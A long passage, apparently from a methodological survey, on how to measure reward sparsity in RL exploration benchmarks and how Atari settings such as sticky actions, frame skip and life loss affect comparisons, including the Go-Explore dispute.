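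There are good reasons to doubt that results carry over between MiniGrid and Atari. Most MiniGrid layouts change between episodes and Atari maps do not, and this difference alone can change whether episodic or lasting bonuses perform better. MiniGrid observations are also small and clean, with no on-screen timer to raise a novelty estimate when the agent has not reached a new place. Even within Atari, results on Montezuma's Revenge do not predict results on other hard games.

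A simple test would be to run the same set of bonuses on both suites with one base algorithm, tune them on separate tasks, and compare the two rankings. The RLeXplore experiments come close, since they cover eight bonuses and both suites, but they include only five Atari games. With only eight bonuses, the rank correlation between the suites would also have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Until someone runs such a test, a gain on MiniGrid is evidence only about MiniGrid, and researchers who want to claim more have to run the Atari games too.

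## Checking how sparse the reward is

Researchers usually label an environment's reward "sparse" or "dense" without further detail. The label matters because an exploration bonus can prove useful only where an agent without one would rarely find the reward. But how rarely it would find the reward depends on the agent, the number of steps in an episode and where the agent starts, as well as the environment.

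### The chance of a first reward

Before its first reward, an agent has little to learn from, so it goes on behaving much as it did when training began. If it finds the reward in a fraction p of its episodes, its chance of finding the reward at least once in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Over 10,000 episodes, a hundredfold difference in p separates probable failure from near-certain success:

| Chance of a find per episode (p) | Average wait for the first find | Chance of at least one find in 10,000 episodes |
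|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 episodes | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 episodes | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 episodes | Nearly 100% |

A bonus can help most in the first row. In the middle row, more than a third of identical training runs get no reward, purely by chance. In the last row, the agent finds the reward by chance about ten times without a bonus.

A task can easily move between these rows. For example, suppose an agent in a long corridor steps left or right at random, and the reward lies some distance to its right.

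| How the agent moves | Squares to the reward | Step limit | p | Chance of a find in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random direction every step | 40 | 80 | 0.0000057 | 5.5% |
| New random direction every step | 40 | 100 | 0.000055 | 42% |
| New random direction every step | 40 | 150 | 0.0011 | Nearly 100% |
| New random direction every step | 30 | 80 | 0.00075 | 99.9% |
| New random direction every ten steps | 40 | 80 | 0.18 | Nearly 100% |

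Raising the step limit from 80 to 150 takes the agent from probably never finding the reward to almost certainly finding it. The extra experience doesn't explain the difference, because with a fixed total of one million steps, the chances of finding the reward in the first three rows are 7%, 42% and 99.9%. Starting ten squares closer has almost the same effect as the longer limit. The agent in the last row moves in each direction it picks for ten steps, a simplified form of εz-greedy exploration, and finds the reward in 18% of episodes. The agent in the first row would need about 177,000 episodes on average to find it once.

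Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built a family of tasks in which this dependence on the agent is extreme. The agent starts near the left end of a chain of N states and has N + 9 steps per episode. They counted a task as learned after 100 episodes with the best possible return. An agent that explores one step at a time, such as an epsilon-greedy agent, needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which is 611 for a chain of 20 states and about 524,000 for a chain of 30. Each experiment lasted 2,000 episodes, fewer than such an agent needs on average for chains of 22 or more states.

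Osband and colleagues' own method, bootstrapped DQN, keeps several estimates of how good each action is. It picks one at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, so its exploration has a consistent direction. It was the only algorithm they tested that performed well as the chains grew longer.

The formula doesn't account for changes in p before the agent finds any reward, which can happen if the game also has penalties. In the Atari game Pitfall!, agents can lose points without ever gaining any, which may teach them to stay where they are. Bellemare and colleagues trained A3C, an algorithm that plays many copies of a game at once, on Pitfall! with and without their pseudo-count bonus. It averaged −9 points without the bonus and −156 with it. Estimates of p should therefore count only positive rewards.

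Second, finding the reward once may not be enough to learn from. PPO, the base algorithm in most of the RLeXplore experiments, trains on each batch of experience a few times and then discards it. In Yuan and colleagues' MiniGrid experiments, it made four passes. An agent with a replay memory can reuse a rewarded episode many more times, so the same p can be enough for one algorithm and too low for another.

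### How the 2016 classification sorted Atari games

Most Atari exploration papers use labels that come from an appendix by Bellemare and colleagues, who called their classification a "rough taxonomy". They labelled a game easy if local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to learn a high-scoring policy, and hard otherwise. They then divided each group in two. The counts below come from the version that Taïga and colleagues reprinted.

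| Group | What distinguishes it | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, human-optimal | Local exploration finds a good way to play | 28 | Boxing, Space Invaders |
| Easy, score exploit | Local exploration finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective | 8 | Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest |
| Hard, dense reward | Local exploration falls short although rewards are frequent | 10 | Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert |
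| Hard, sparse reward | Local exploration falls short and rewards are rare | 7 | Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge |

Bellemare and colleagues gave no cut-off for a high score or for a rare reward. They also used two standards for "hard". In the appendix, a game is hard if epsilon-greedy exploration is not sufficient, but in the main text it is hard if epsilon-greedy is inefficient. A game that an epsilon-greedy agent learns slowly would therefore be hard by the main text's standard but easy by the appendix's. They divided only the hard games into sparse and dense, so the classification doesn't show how rare the rewards are in the other 36 games.

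Some games with dense rewards are hard because frequent rewards do not always lead an agent towards a high score. Osband and colleagues note that in many Atari games, small rewards always lie along the path of the best policy, and suggest this may be crucial to the success of epsilon-greedy agents. If a game instead gave a small reward for dying, they argue, such agents would have no hope of solving it. Its rewards would be dense, but exploration would be harder than if it had no small rewards.

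The 2016 results fit the labels loosely. Bellemare and colleagues list ten games in which DQN failed to score 50% better than random play, and four of them (Asteroids, Double Dunk, Ice Hockey and Skiing) are in the easy group. They list 14 such games for A3C, six of them in the easy group. The test is crude, since "50% better" has no clear meaning in games such as Skiing, where scores are negative. But A3C scored zero in Enduro, which is also in the easy group and doesn't have this problem.

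### Games that do not fit their labels

Freeway is the clearest example of a game that doesn't fit the sparse-reward label. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores by reaching the far side. Rainbow with epsilon-greedy exploration averaged about 32 points after only 10 million frames.

In the 2016 paper that introduced the label, DQN averaged 30.6 points on Freeway without an exploration bonus, while A3C failed. Taïga and colleagues attribute such cases to the arrival of stronger algorithms, but that does not explain Freeway. The scores below are averages after 200 million frames with sticky actions.

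| Game | 2016 group | DQN | A3C | A3C with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Hard, sparse | 30.6 | 0 | 27.3 |
| Venture | Hard, sparse | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Zaxxon | Hard, dense | 2,334 | 121 | 7,956 |
| Enduro | Easy, human-optimal | 348 | 0 | 749 |
| Kangaroo | Easy, score exploit | 4,170 | 47 | 5,476 |

The rewards in Enduro and Freeway were equally hard for A3C to find, but neither was a serious obstacle for DQN. A researcher who tested the exploration bonus only on A3C would therefore conclude that it solves Freeway, while one who started from DQN would not see a problem there.

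The likely reason is how the two algorithms behave before they have learned anything. Bellemare and colleagues showed that a fixed policy of pressing "up" for 500,000 frames reached the top of the screen 1,285 times, or about once every 390 frames. An untrained epsilon-greedy agent mostly repeats whichever action its network happens to rate highest, so if that action is "up", it crosses the road repeatedly. A3C initially chooses among actions with nearly equal probability, so its moves up and down mostly cancel. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits the scores.

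The seven games with the "hard, sparse" label also differ widely among themselves. The next table follows Taïga and colleagues' epsilon-greedy agent through training.

| Game | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 32.3 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Solaris | 1,165 | 2,273 | 2,188 | 1,793 |
| Gravitar | 229 | 1,148 | 1,763 | 1,999 |
| Venture | 25 | 1,460 | 1,541 | 1,592 |
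| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.5 | 553 | 780 | 780 |
| Private Eye | 77 | 128 | 12,285 | 26,039 |
| Pitfall! | −13.3 | −4.0 | −9.8 | −5.3 |

Without a bonus, Venture looks almost hopeless after 10 million frames, but by 50 million the agent has reached more than 90% of its final score. In Private Eye the score climbs later still, and in Pitfall! it never does. Gravitar may not belong in the group. Bellemare and colleagues count A3C with a bonus as a failure there because its 246 points did not beat random play by 50%, so random play must earn at least about 160 points. Something other than finding a first reward must make the game difficult.

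Labels have become less consistent since 2016. Yuan and colleagues list the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and four other Atari games as "dense" in their table of environments, but in their conclusion they include the same five games among the "complex sparse-reward tasks". They may have used "dense" for any game that awards points in many places, unlike MiniGrid, which gives a reward once per episode. Used that way, the label doesn't show whether an agent will ever find the points.

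They also describe all five games as hard to explore, including Seaquest, which the 2016 classification puts in the easy group. This affects their conclusion that bonuses generally help in hard-exploration games. In Seaquest, five of the seven bonuses they report beat the agent without one. In the other four games together, the bonus helped in only 6 of 28 comparisons. But the agent without a bonus already averaged 942 points in Seaquest, so it had no trouble finding a first reward, and the bonus must have helped in some other way.

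### MiniGrid's shrinking reward

A longer step limit in MiniGrid gives a wandering agent more time to reach the goal. It also raises the reward for the same performance, because the reward for a success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). An agent that succeeds in 100 steps receives 0.55 under a limit of 200 and 0.91 under a limit of 1,000. Returns from papers that set different limits are therefore not comparable, even if the agents behave identically.

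The formula also makes the mean return differ from the success rate. A success gives a reward between 0.1 and 1, so a mean return of 0.6 could come from an agent that succeeds almost instantly in 60% of episodes, or from one that always succeeds but uses 44% of its allowed steps. Yuan and colleagues report mean returns as success rates in their summary of MiniGrid results, turning 0.6 into 60%. The real success rates must be at least that high and could be much higher.

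MiniGrid's DoorKey tasks are almost always labelled "sparse", but PPO can earn reward in them without an exploration bonus. On the 16-by-16 version, Yuan and colleagues report a mean return of 0.37 for plain PPO after 10 million steps and 0.12 for PPO with the RIDE bonus. An earlier test of IMPALA without a bonus had found a return of zero. On the 8-by-8 version, plain PPO reached 0.22 after one million steps, compared with zero in an earlier test of A2C. If a bonus raises IMPALA's return from zero, it has made the task learnable, but the same return with PPO might be no improvement.

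### AntMaze and PointMaze

Researchers can choose between a sparse and a dense reward in the robot mazes. According to *Ant Maze*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the environment, the sparse version of AntMaze gives a reward of 1 when the robot is within half a metre of the goal and 0 otherwise. In the dense version, the reward at every step is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal. The sparse reward is the default, and the dense one requires "Dense" in the environment's name. PointMaze has the same two versions.

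The dense reward, which is based on distance to the goal, gives the agent feedback at every step, but in a U-shaped maze much of that feedback is misleading. The start and the goal can be on opposite sides of a wall, with the only route around its far end. The agent then has to move away from the goal before it can approach it, and the reward penalises this first part of the correct route. Switching from a sparse to a dense reward can therefore replace one exploration problem with another.

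The exact formula matters too, because a change of sign would be enough to alter the best behaviour. If the reward were positive and grew as the agent neared the goal, and the episode ended on arrival, the agent could earn more by waiting just outside the goal than by reaching it. Farama Foundation's *Umaze Dense*, a page for a PointMaze dataset, also gives the dense reward as the negative distance. But Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics*, a copy of the release notes, records a later correction to the description of PointMaze's dense reward, so it is safer to read the formula in the installed code.

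The software picks one maze cell for the robot and one for the goal, then shifts each position by up to 0.25 metres along both axes. The AntMaze page lists UMaze, the U-shaped maze, among the versions with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Other versions randomise the goal, or both positions. However, Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023) state that both positions are random by default from release 1.2.1, and that from release 1.2.3 the software chooses among the empty cells if the map does not specify any. A random goal sometimes lies close to the robot, so the reward is much less sparse on average than with a fixed goal at the far end. To be sure which cells are used, researchers can set both themselves at the start of each episode.

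The `continuing_task` setting determines whether the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. If the episode ends there, the sparse return is 0 or 1. If it continues, the `reset_target` setting determines whether the goal moves. The two official descriptions of `reset_target` contradict each other. According to the AntMaze page, "true" keeps the goal where it is, but according to the release notes, "true" moves it.

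The return depends heavily on what happens after the robot reaches the goal. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it is at the goal, and first reaches it at step 700 of a 1,000-step episode. If the episode ends there, the robot scores 1. If the goal moves each time the robot reaches it, the robot scores the number of goals it reaches. If the goal stays in place and the episode continues, the robot can score about 300 by standing still. Readers can't interpret a reported return unless the paper also gives these settings.

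**Episode length**

The robot in AntMaze makes 20 decisions per simulated second, so a limit of 1,000 steps gives it 50 seconds. The documentation's example of changing the limit sets it to 100 steps, or five seconds, in which an untrained four-legged robot would have to learn to walk and then get through the maze. Limits for PointMaze can be compared with the dataset on the Farama Foundation's *Umaze* page, where a controller that already knew the route through the U-shaped maze completed 11,447 trips between random locations in one million steps, or about 87 steps per trip.

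### What changed between versions

AntMaze and PointMaze both come from D4RL, a collection of recorded data for training agents without further interaction. The PointMaze data come from D4RL's Maze2D tasks, according to Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*. Farama moved the mazes to its own library, Gymnasium-Robotics, in January 2023 and warned that the settings were not identical to the originals. Later releases changed how easy the reward is to find, sometimes by fixing errors.

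| Release | Change | What it means for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 | Random start and goal by default | Some episodes become much easier |
| 1.2.3 (AntMaze v4) | The software computes the reward before it moves the goal | Earlier, continuing tasks always paid zero |
| 1.2.3 (AntMaze v4) | The robot can no longer start at the goal | Earlier, it could begin an episode already successful |
| 1.3 (AntMaze v5) | A newer version of the robot, with support for other robot models | Older results may not be comparable |
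| 1.3.1 | Correction of the entry points, which tell the library what code to run for v5 | Results from release 1.3 need checking |

The two errors that AntMaze v4 fixed had opposite effects. One made the sparse reward impossible to earn in continuing tasks, so a comparison would have shown every exploration bonus failing equally. The other meant that an agent could begin an episode at the goal without having explored. Neither error would be visible in a table of final scores, so the version number is needed to identify which AntMaze task was used.

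### RLeXplore's AntMaze test

Yuan and colleagues tested the exploration bonuses RND, ICM and Disagreement on AntMaze UMaze v5 with the sparse reward. The base algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which suits continuous actions. They report that after one million training steps, agents with a bonus found the goal more often than SAC alone.

They show this result only as learning curves. For this test, they do not report the number of training runs, the step limit or whether the episode ended at the goal, and all three affect how far the curves can be trusted. Plain SAC evidently reached the goal some of the time, so the task could be solved without a bonus. The result is encouraging for the three bonuses but is not enough evidence to rank them.

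According to the official documentation, the 27 numbers in the agent's observation describe the robot's height, posture and movement. They leave out its horizontal position in the maze, which the software supplies separately. If the bonus used only the 27 numbers, it rewarded unfamiliar postures and movements instead of unfamiliar places. That could still help a robot learn to walk, and walking might explain the improved results.

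The robot may also be able to pass through the walls of the same maze. In the bug report *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, a user named abagaria describes this happening in AntMaze UMaze v5 during training with a count-based bonus. It happened rarely at first but more often as training went on, because passing through a wall led the agent to unfamiliar states, which the bonus rewards. Such a bug would favour exploration bonuses in particular, because they would help the agent find the shortcut. There is no sign that it affected the RLeXplore test, but a video of a few successful episodes would help rule it out.

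### Testing without the task reward

Researchers can avoid this problem by training the agent on its bonus alone, as Burda and colleagues did with RND, and using the task reward only for scoring. The result then does not depend on whether the agent happened to find a first reward. Yuan and colleagues did this in the first level of Super Mario Bros. They divided the return by 3,000, roughly the most an agent can earn there, to estimate how much of the level it completed.

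| Bonus | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 50% | 100% |
| ICM | 2% | 30% |

These figures are the share of the level completed, averaged over three training runs, so an agent that scores 30% may never have finished the level. The paper's summary table presents RIDE's 50% as a success rate after 10 million steps, but according to the appendix, both the measure and the step count are wrong.

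Super Mario Bros. suits this kind of test because new scenery lies in the direction of the finish. Yuan and colleagues chose it because good exploration there is closely tied to progress in the game. In a task where the novelty lies elsewhere, such as the alarm environment with its random display, a reward-free score would mostly measure how well the environment's layout matches the bonus. Withholding the task reward also leaves untested whether a method can stop exploring and exploit a reward once it has found one, which a practical method must do.

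Measuring coverage directly avoids part of this difficulty. Bellemare and colleagues read the current room number in Montezuma's Revenge from the game's memory, which the agent could not see. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with their bonus had visited 15 rooms, while one without it had visited two. Both agents received the task reward in training, so room counts can supplement an ordinary benchmark as well as measure exploration in reward-free tests.

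The DQN agents learned partly from the full return of each episode, as well as from DQN's usual step-by-step estimates. When Bellemare and colleagues removed the full return, the room counts showed that the agent with a bonus still explored much more than the one without, but its performance soon deteriorated. The agent was failing to learn from what it had found, though its score alone would have suggested that the bonus had failed.

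### Measuring sparsity instead of naming it

A measured reward rate is far more informative than the label "sparse". Before training, a researcher can run a random policy in the benchmark's exact setting, with the same step limit, starting positions and version, and count the episodes that contain a positive reward. The report can then say, for example, "Random play reached the goal in 3 of 300,000 episodes of at most 80 steps". The untrained agent needs the same test because, as Freeway shows, it may behave quite differently from a policy that picks every action with equal probability.

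Finding no reward is harder to interpret. If a policy fails in n independent episodes, the true p could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Ten thousand failures are therefore consistent with a p of 0.0003. With that p, an agent would have a 95% chance of finding the reward during 10,000 episodes of training. To show that this chance is below 10%, random play has to fail in about 28 times as many episodes as the training run will contain, or roughly 284,000 episodes here.

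Measuring sparsity with random play takes little compute in a small grid world, where the simulator is fast and no learning is needed. It is less practical in AntMaze, where a training run of one million steps with 1,000-step episodes would require 28 million steps of random play. There, researchers can get a better measurement from the base algorithm trained without a bonus, which the comparison needs anyway, by recording how many runs reached the goal and how many steps each took to first reach it.

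An average rate can hide large differences between levels. In Procgen Maze, for example, the goal is close to the start in some mazes. Also, p doesn't describe what happens after the first reward. In Private Eye, the epsilon-greedy agent's average score doubled between 100 and 200 million frames, long after the agent had begun to collect points. Plotting how many separate rewards the agent reaches over time would show whether exploration is still the obstacle at that stage.

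## Fixing the rules of the game

The software between the agent and the game also affects how rare rewards are. It determines whether the game has any randomness, how long each button press lasts, which buttons the agent can use and when an episode ends. Two research groups can therefore report scores in Montezuma's Revenge after testing their agents under quite different rules.

### Memorising a game that never varies

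The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, each game always starts in the same state, and the same button presses on the same frames always produce the same result. An agent can therefore score well by finding one good sequence of button presses and repeating it, without responding to what is on the screen.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this directly:

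1. It stores every distinct history of actions and screens as a separate point in a branching tree.
2. It plays an episode by following the best path found so far, with an occasional random action. Random actions become rarer at points it has visited often.
3. When the episode ends, it works backwards along the path and updates the value of each action: q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b). Here r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the history that results, and the maximum runs over the next actions b. An untried action has a value of minus infinity.
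4. It starts the next episode with the updated tree.

The Brute needs to try each action only once at each point, because the game will respond the same way next time. Each value is therefore a guaranteed minimum that the agent can collect again by repeating the same actions. Anyone rebuilding the Brute would have to guess how often it acts at random, because the paper's two appendices give rates that differ by at least a factor of ten.

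Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. They averaged the Brute's scores over 24 training runs and DQN's over five.

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
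| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier test with a different scoring procedure, it beat the best learning algorithm of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by 62% in Beam Rider and by at least 87% in the other four games, while DQN's largest drop was 11%.

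### How sticky actions work

Suppose the agent chooses action a_t at frame t. The emulator, the program that imitates the console, then executes

A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, or A_{t−1} with probability ς

where A_{t−1} is the action it executed on the previous frame. The stickiness ς is usually 0.25. A new action takes effect exactly k frames late with probability ς^k(1 − ς), so the average delay is a third of a frame, or about six thousandths of a second.

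Such small delays are enough to ruin a memorised sequence. If the sequence changes action 50 times, all 50 changes will happen on time in only about one attempt in 1.8 million (0.75 to the power of 50). In many games a few late moves would do little harm, but one late frame can produce a screen that the Brute has never encountered at that point, so it has no stored values for choosing its next action. An agent that has learned to choose actions based on the screen can continue from wherever it ends up.

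The agent can also switch actions before a delayed action does harm. In Q\*bert, where a wrong move can send the player off a pyramid, the agent can stop pressing a direction before reaching the edge. A fixed random delay would continue the old action even after the agent stopped choosing it.

Most agents choose an action only once every four frames, but the emulator applies stickiness to each frame separately, so only 0.4% of choices have no effect. Software that applied the same 0.25 probability once per choice would discard a quarter of the agent's choices, making the game much harder.

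Machado and colleagues intended sticky actions to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that do not memorise. DQN's scores were mostly consistent with that aim, but Sarsa, the other learning algorithm they tested, lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. Both algorithms also scored below earlier published results in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout agents scored far lower with sticky actions than in the fully deterministic game. Scores with and without sticky actions therefore should not be ranked together, even if no agent memorises.

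### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had already tried several other ways to discourage memorising.

| Method | How it works | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-op starts | The agent does nothing for a random number of turns, usually up to 30 | The agent keeps full control of its actions | The game is deterministic after the start, and in Freeway the wait has no effect |
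| Human starts | The episode begins at a random point from a person's game | It tests the agent in varied situations | The game is deterministic after the start, and the choice of points affects the possible score |
| Random action noise | A random action sometimes replaces the chosen one | It resembles epsilon-greedy exploration | One wrong move can be fatal, as in Q\*bert |
| Random frame skips | Each action lasts a random number of frames | It changes only the timing of actions | The agent cannot react until the action ends |
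| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes continues | The randomness lasts all episode, and the agent can still change its mind | Some agents that do not memorise also lose points |

No-op starts are a weak defence because a limit of 30 no-ops allows only 31 different openings, and an algorithm like the Brute could memorise a sequence of actions for each. Human starts make scores harder to compare because an agent that starts late in a game of Pong, for example, cannot earn the 21 points available in a full game.

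The case for sticky actions over random frame skips is weaker, since both disturb timing throughout the episode. Machado and colleagues report scores for the Brute only with sticky actions, so their preference rests mostly on design reasons. They do reproduce a 2015 experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone compared agents that memorised with agents trained under random disturbances on 61 games. The memorising agents did better in the deterministic games and worse under several kinds of mild randomness.

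### The dispute over Go-Explore

In November 2018, a team at Uber openly used determinism as part of an exploration method. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported an average of more than 400,000 points, compared with a previous best of 11,347.

Go-Explore's first phase groups similar game states into "cells" and keeps an archive of the best route to each one. It repeatedly picks a cell, loads a saved copy of the game at that point, takes random actions, and records any new cells or better routes. This phase uses no neural network, and *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) describes it as "essentially a biased random tree search".

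The simplest cells were screens shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. The version that passed 400,000 points used domain knowledge instead. Its cells recorded the facts the researchers considered relevant (the agent's room, position, level and number of keys), which hand-written code read from the screen.

Loading a saved game lets the agent skip the journey back to a distant room. The agent solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the route each time. Go-Explore also needs determinism because it assembles a route from pieces that it found at different times, and the whole route works from the start only if the game responds exactly as before.

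The result is a list of button presses as fragile as the Brute's. A second phase, robustification, therefore trains a neural network to play from the screen, using the list as a demonstration. The training method comes from OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration*. The agent first practises from a point near the end of the demonstration. Once it succeeds there, the starting point moves earlier, step by step, until the agent can play from the beginning. Lehman and colleagues used random no-op starts both in this phase and when testing the finished networks.

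Critics objected that sticky actions existed to stop algorithms from exploiting determinism. Go-Explore had removed randomness from the hardest part, finding the rewards, while competing methods such as RND had dealt with it throughout training. Lehman and colleagues replied in two notes that December. They had not known of the move to sticky actions. They now tested the existing networks with sticky actions, then repeated the robustification phase with sticky actions included.

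| Sticky actions | Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | Pitfall!, domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no-op starts only) | 35,410 | 469,209 | Over 21,000 |
| In the test only | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| In robustification and the test | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

(The first note attaches the figures 19,540 and 72,543 to the wrong versions.)

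The networks had learned to cope with no-op starts, but sticky actions cut their scores by 45% to 85%, so no-op starts had evidently been a poor test of robustness. Robustifying the networks with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in two of the three columns and raised the third from 15% to 60% of the original score.

These results resolved the objection about testing, but the objection about training remained. Lehman and colleagues argued that the field needed two benchmarks, one with randomness only in the final test and one with randomness throughout. Engineers usually train robots in simulators, which they can make deterministic, so they may care only whether the finished policy works in the real world. This is a good reason to have both benchmarks, but it does not make the original comparison with RND fair. The team accepted that RND still held the record for training with randomness.

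*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) later addressed training as well, adding a "policy-based" version of Go-Explore that does not load saved games. It trains one network to travel to a given target cell by following the best known route cell by cell. The agent then explores from there at random or by giving the same network new targets. All the scores below come from tests with sticky actions.

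| Version of Go-Explore | Copes with randomness while exploring | Domain knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads saved games | No | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Loads saved games | No | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Policy-based | Yes | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The policy-based version scored more than eight times the previous best of 11,618 in Montezuma's Revenge, so Go-Explore can work without saved games. However, it scored only 6% as much as the version that loaded saved games and had the same domain knowledge. The policy-based version was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Ecoffet and colleagues tested it on only these two games and only with domain knowledge. The comparison with RND is still uneven because RND doesn't use domain knowledge.

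The rules also affect who holds a record. Ecoffet and colleagues list the previous best score in Pitfall! as zero because they count only results with sticky actions. NGU had scored higher than Go-Explore did without domain knowledge, but its test did not use sticky actions.

### Frames, buttons and lives

Researchers set other rules besides randomness. Castro trained DQN while varying four of them: frame skip, frame stacking, the action set and whether losing a life ends the episode. He used five runs per setting and reports that all four can have a large effect on performance. His results are enough to establish that these settings matter, but he gives only learning curves, without numbers, for one algorithm, so we can't tell how much the settings would matter for an exploration bonus.

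**Frame skip** is the number of frames each chosen action lasts. The usual value is now 4, but early Atari research used 5, as did Machado and colleagues. A longer skip makes random exploration less jittery, much as εz-greedy does. An agent that moves at a steady speed and picks directions at random ends up about twice as far from its starting point with a skip of 4 as with no skip, over the same number of frames. A longer skip can therefore make the reward easier to find even when the exploration method is unchanged.

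**Frame stacking** gives the agent several recent images at once, normally four. A single image would not show which way an enemy is moving, so the agent could not tell some dangerous situations from safe ones. With a skip of 4, the stack spans about a fifth of a second.

**The action set** can include all 18 combinations of joystick position and fire button, or only those that have different effects in a particular game. In Phoenix, the smaller set has eight actions. Three of the 18 combinations move the ship left without firing, so an agent choosing at random from the full set does this 17% of the time. Only one action in the smaller set does this, which lowers the rate to 12.5%. Machado and colleagues used all 18 actions, but most libraries now default to the smaller set.

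**Losing a life** can end a training episode, or the episode can continue until the game is over. Ending it may teach the agent to avoid dying. The original DQN agent was trained this way but tested on whole games. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, noting that the number of lives is game-specific information and that ending episodes early can reduce performance. The choice could also affect episodic bonuses such as E3B, because if losing a life ends the episode, the agent can earn the bonus again for rooms it has just visited.

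According to Castro, losing a life does not end the episode by default in Dopamine or Gymnasium, but it does in Stable-Baselines3 and in CleanRL, which uses Stable-Baselines3's game-handling code. That code also presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it, which agents trained with other libraries may have to learn to do. Two researchers who follow the same published description and keep their libraries' defaults can therefore train agents on different tasks.

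The three interfaces that Castro compares all clip rewards by default, so a task reward of 1,000 counts as 1 in training. An exploration bonus of 0.5 is half the size of the clipped reward but negligible beside the original 1,000. The same bonus weight β can therefore have a strong effect in an implementation that clips rewards and a weak effect in one that doesn't.

### Steps, frames and training length

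A step usually means one choice by the agent, while a frame is one image from the game. The standard training length of 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, is 50 million steps with a frame skip of 4 and 40 million with a skip of 5. The "Atari 100k" benchmark allows 100,000 steps, which is 400,000 frames. A reader who mistakes steps for frames will misjudge an agent's experience by a factor of four or five.

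Measuring training by the number of episodes can exaggerate the lead of an agent that improves early, because better players survive longer and so get more experience per episode. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend counting frames instead, including skipped ones.

Training length can also reverse a ranking, as their comparison of DQN with Sarsa shows. Their version of Sarsa uses hand-designed features describing coloured shapes and their positions, while DQN learns its features from the screen. The scores are averages with sticky actions, over 24 runs for Sarsa and five for DQN.

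| Game | Algorithm | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotank | Sarsa | 21 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Robotank | DQN | 4 | 28 | 38 | 58 |
| Q\*bert | Sarsa | 3,536 | 4,606 | 5,932 | 6,993 |
| Q\*bert | DQN | 675 | 3,142 | 7,585 | 9,876 |
| Centipede | Sarsa | 8,227 | 12,968 | 15,600 | 1,189 |
| Centipede | DQN | 3,075 | 2,280 | 2,555 | 2,839 |

DQN overtook Sarsa at a different stage of training in each game, and in Centipede it did so only because Sarsa's performance collapsed. DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the 60 games after 10 million frames, but the two were comparable after 100 million. An exploration bonus could produce similar reversals, since looking for unfamiliar states may lower scores early in training and raise them later. Castro recommends that researchers choose the training length to suit their question and explain the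 choice.

An agent's score also depends on how researchers summarize its training run. The original DQN experiments reported the best policy found during training, which would hide Sarsa's collapse in Centipede. Machado and colleagues instead average scores over the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points. Researchers who report the best policy should test it again, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Ecoffet and colleagues did this with 1,000 new episodes.

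The time limit on each episode can also cap the score. Machado and colleagues stopped episodes after 18,000 frames, or five minutes, while the Arcade Learning Environment now defaults to 108,000. Ecoffet and colleagues used a limit of 400,000 frames, nearly two hours, and it still capped their best agents' scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Without it, one agent frequently passed 40 million points after about 58 hours of play.

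### What to look for before comparing two scores

Before comparing two Atari scores, a reader needs to find these settings for both:

| Setting | Values to look for |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Probability of 0 or 0.25, applied per frame or per choice |
| When randomness applies | Throughout training, in a later phase, or only in the test |
| Start of the episode | Fixed, after random no-ops, or from a human's game |
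| Frame skip and stacking | Usually 4 and 4, but sometimes a skip of 5 |
| Action set | All 18 actions or the game's smaller set |
| End of a training episode | Loss of a life or end of the game |
| Time limit | For example, 18,000, 108,000 or 400,000 frames |
| Reward clipping | On or off, and the bonus weight used with it |
| Training length | Total frames, with any figure in steps multiplied by the frame skip |
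| Scoring rule | Last episodes, best policy, or highest score ever reached |
| Special access | Saved games, room numbers, coordinates or other domain knowledge |

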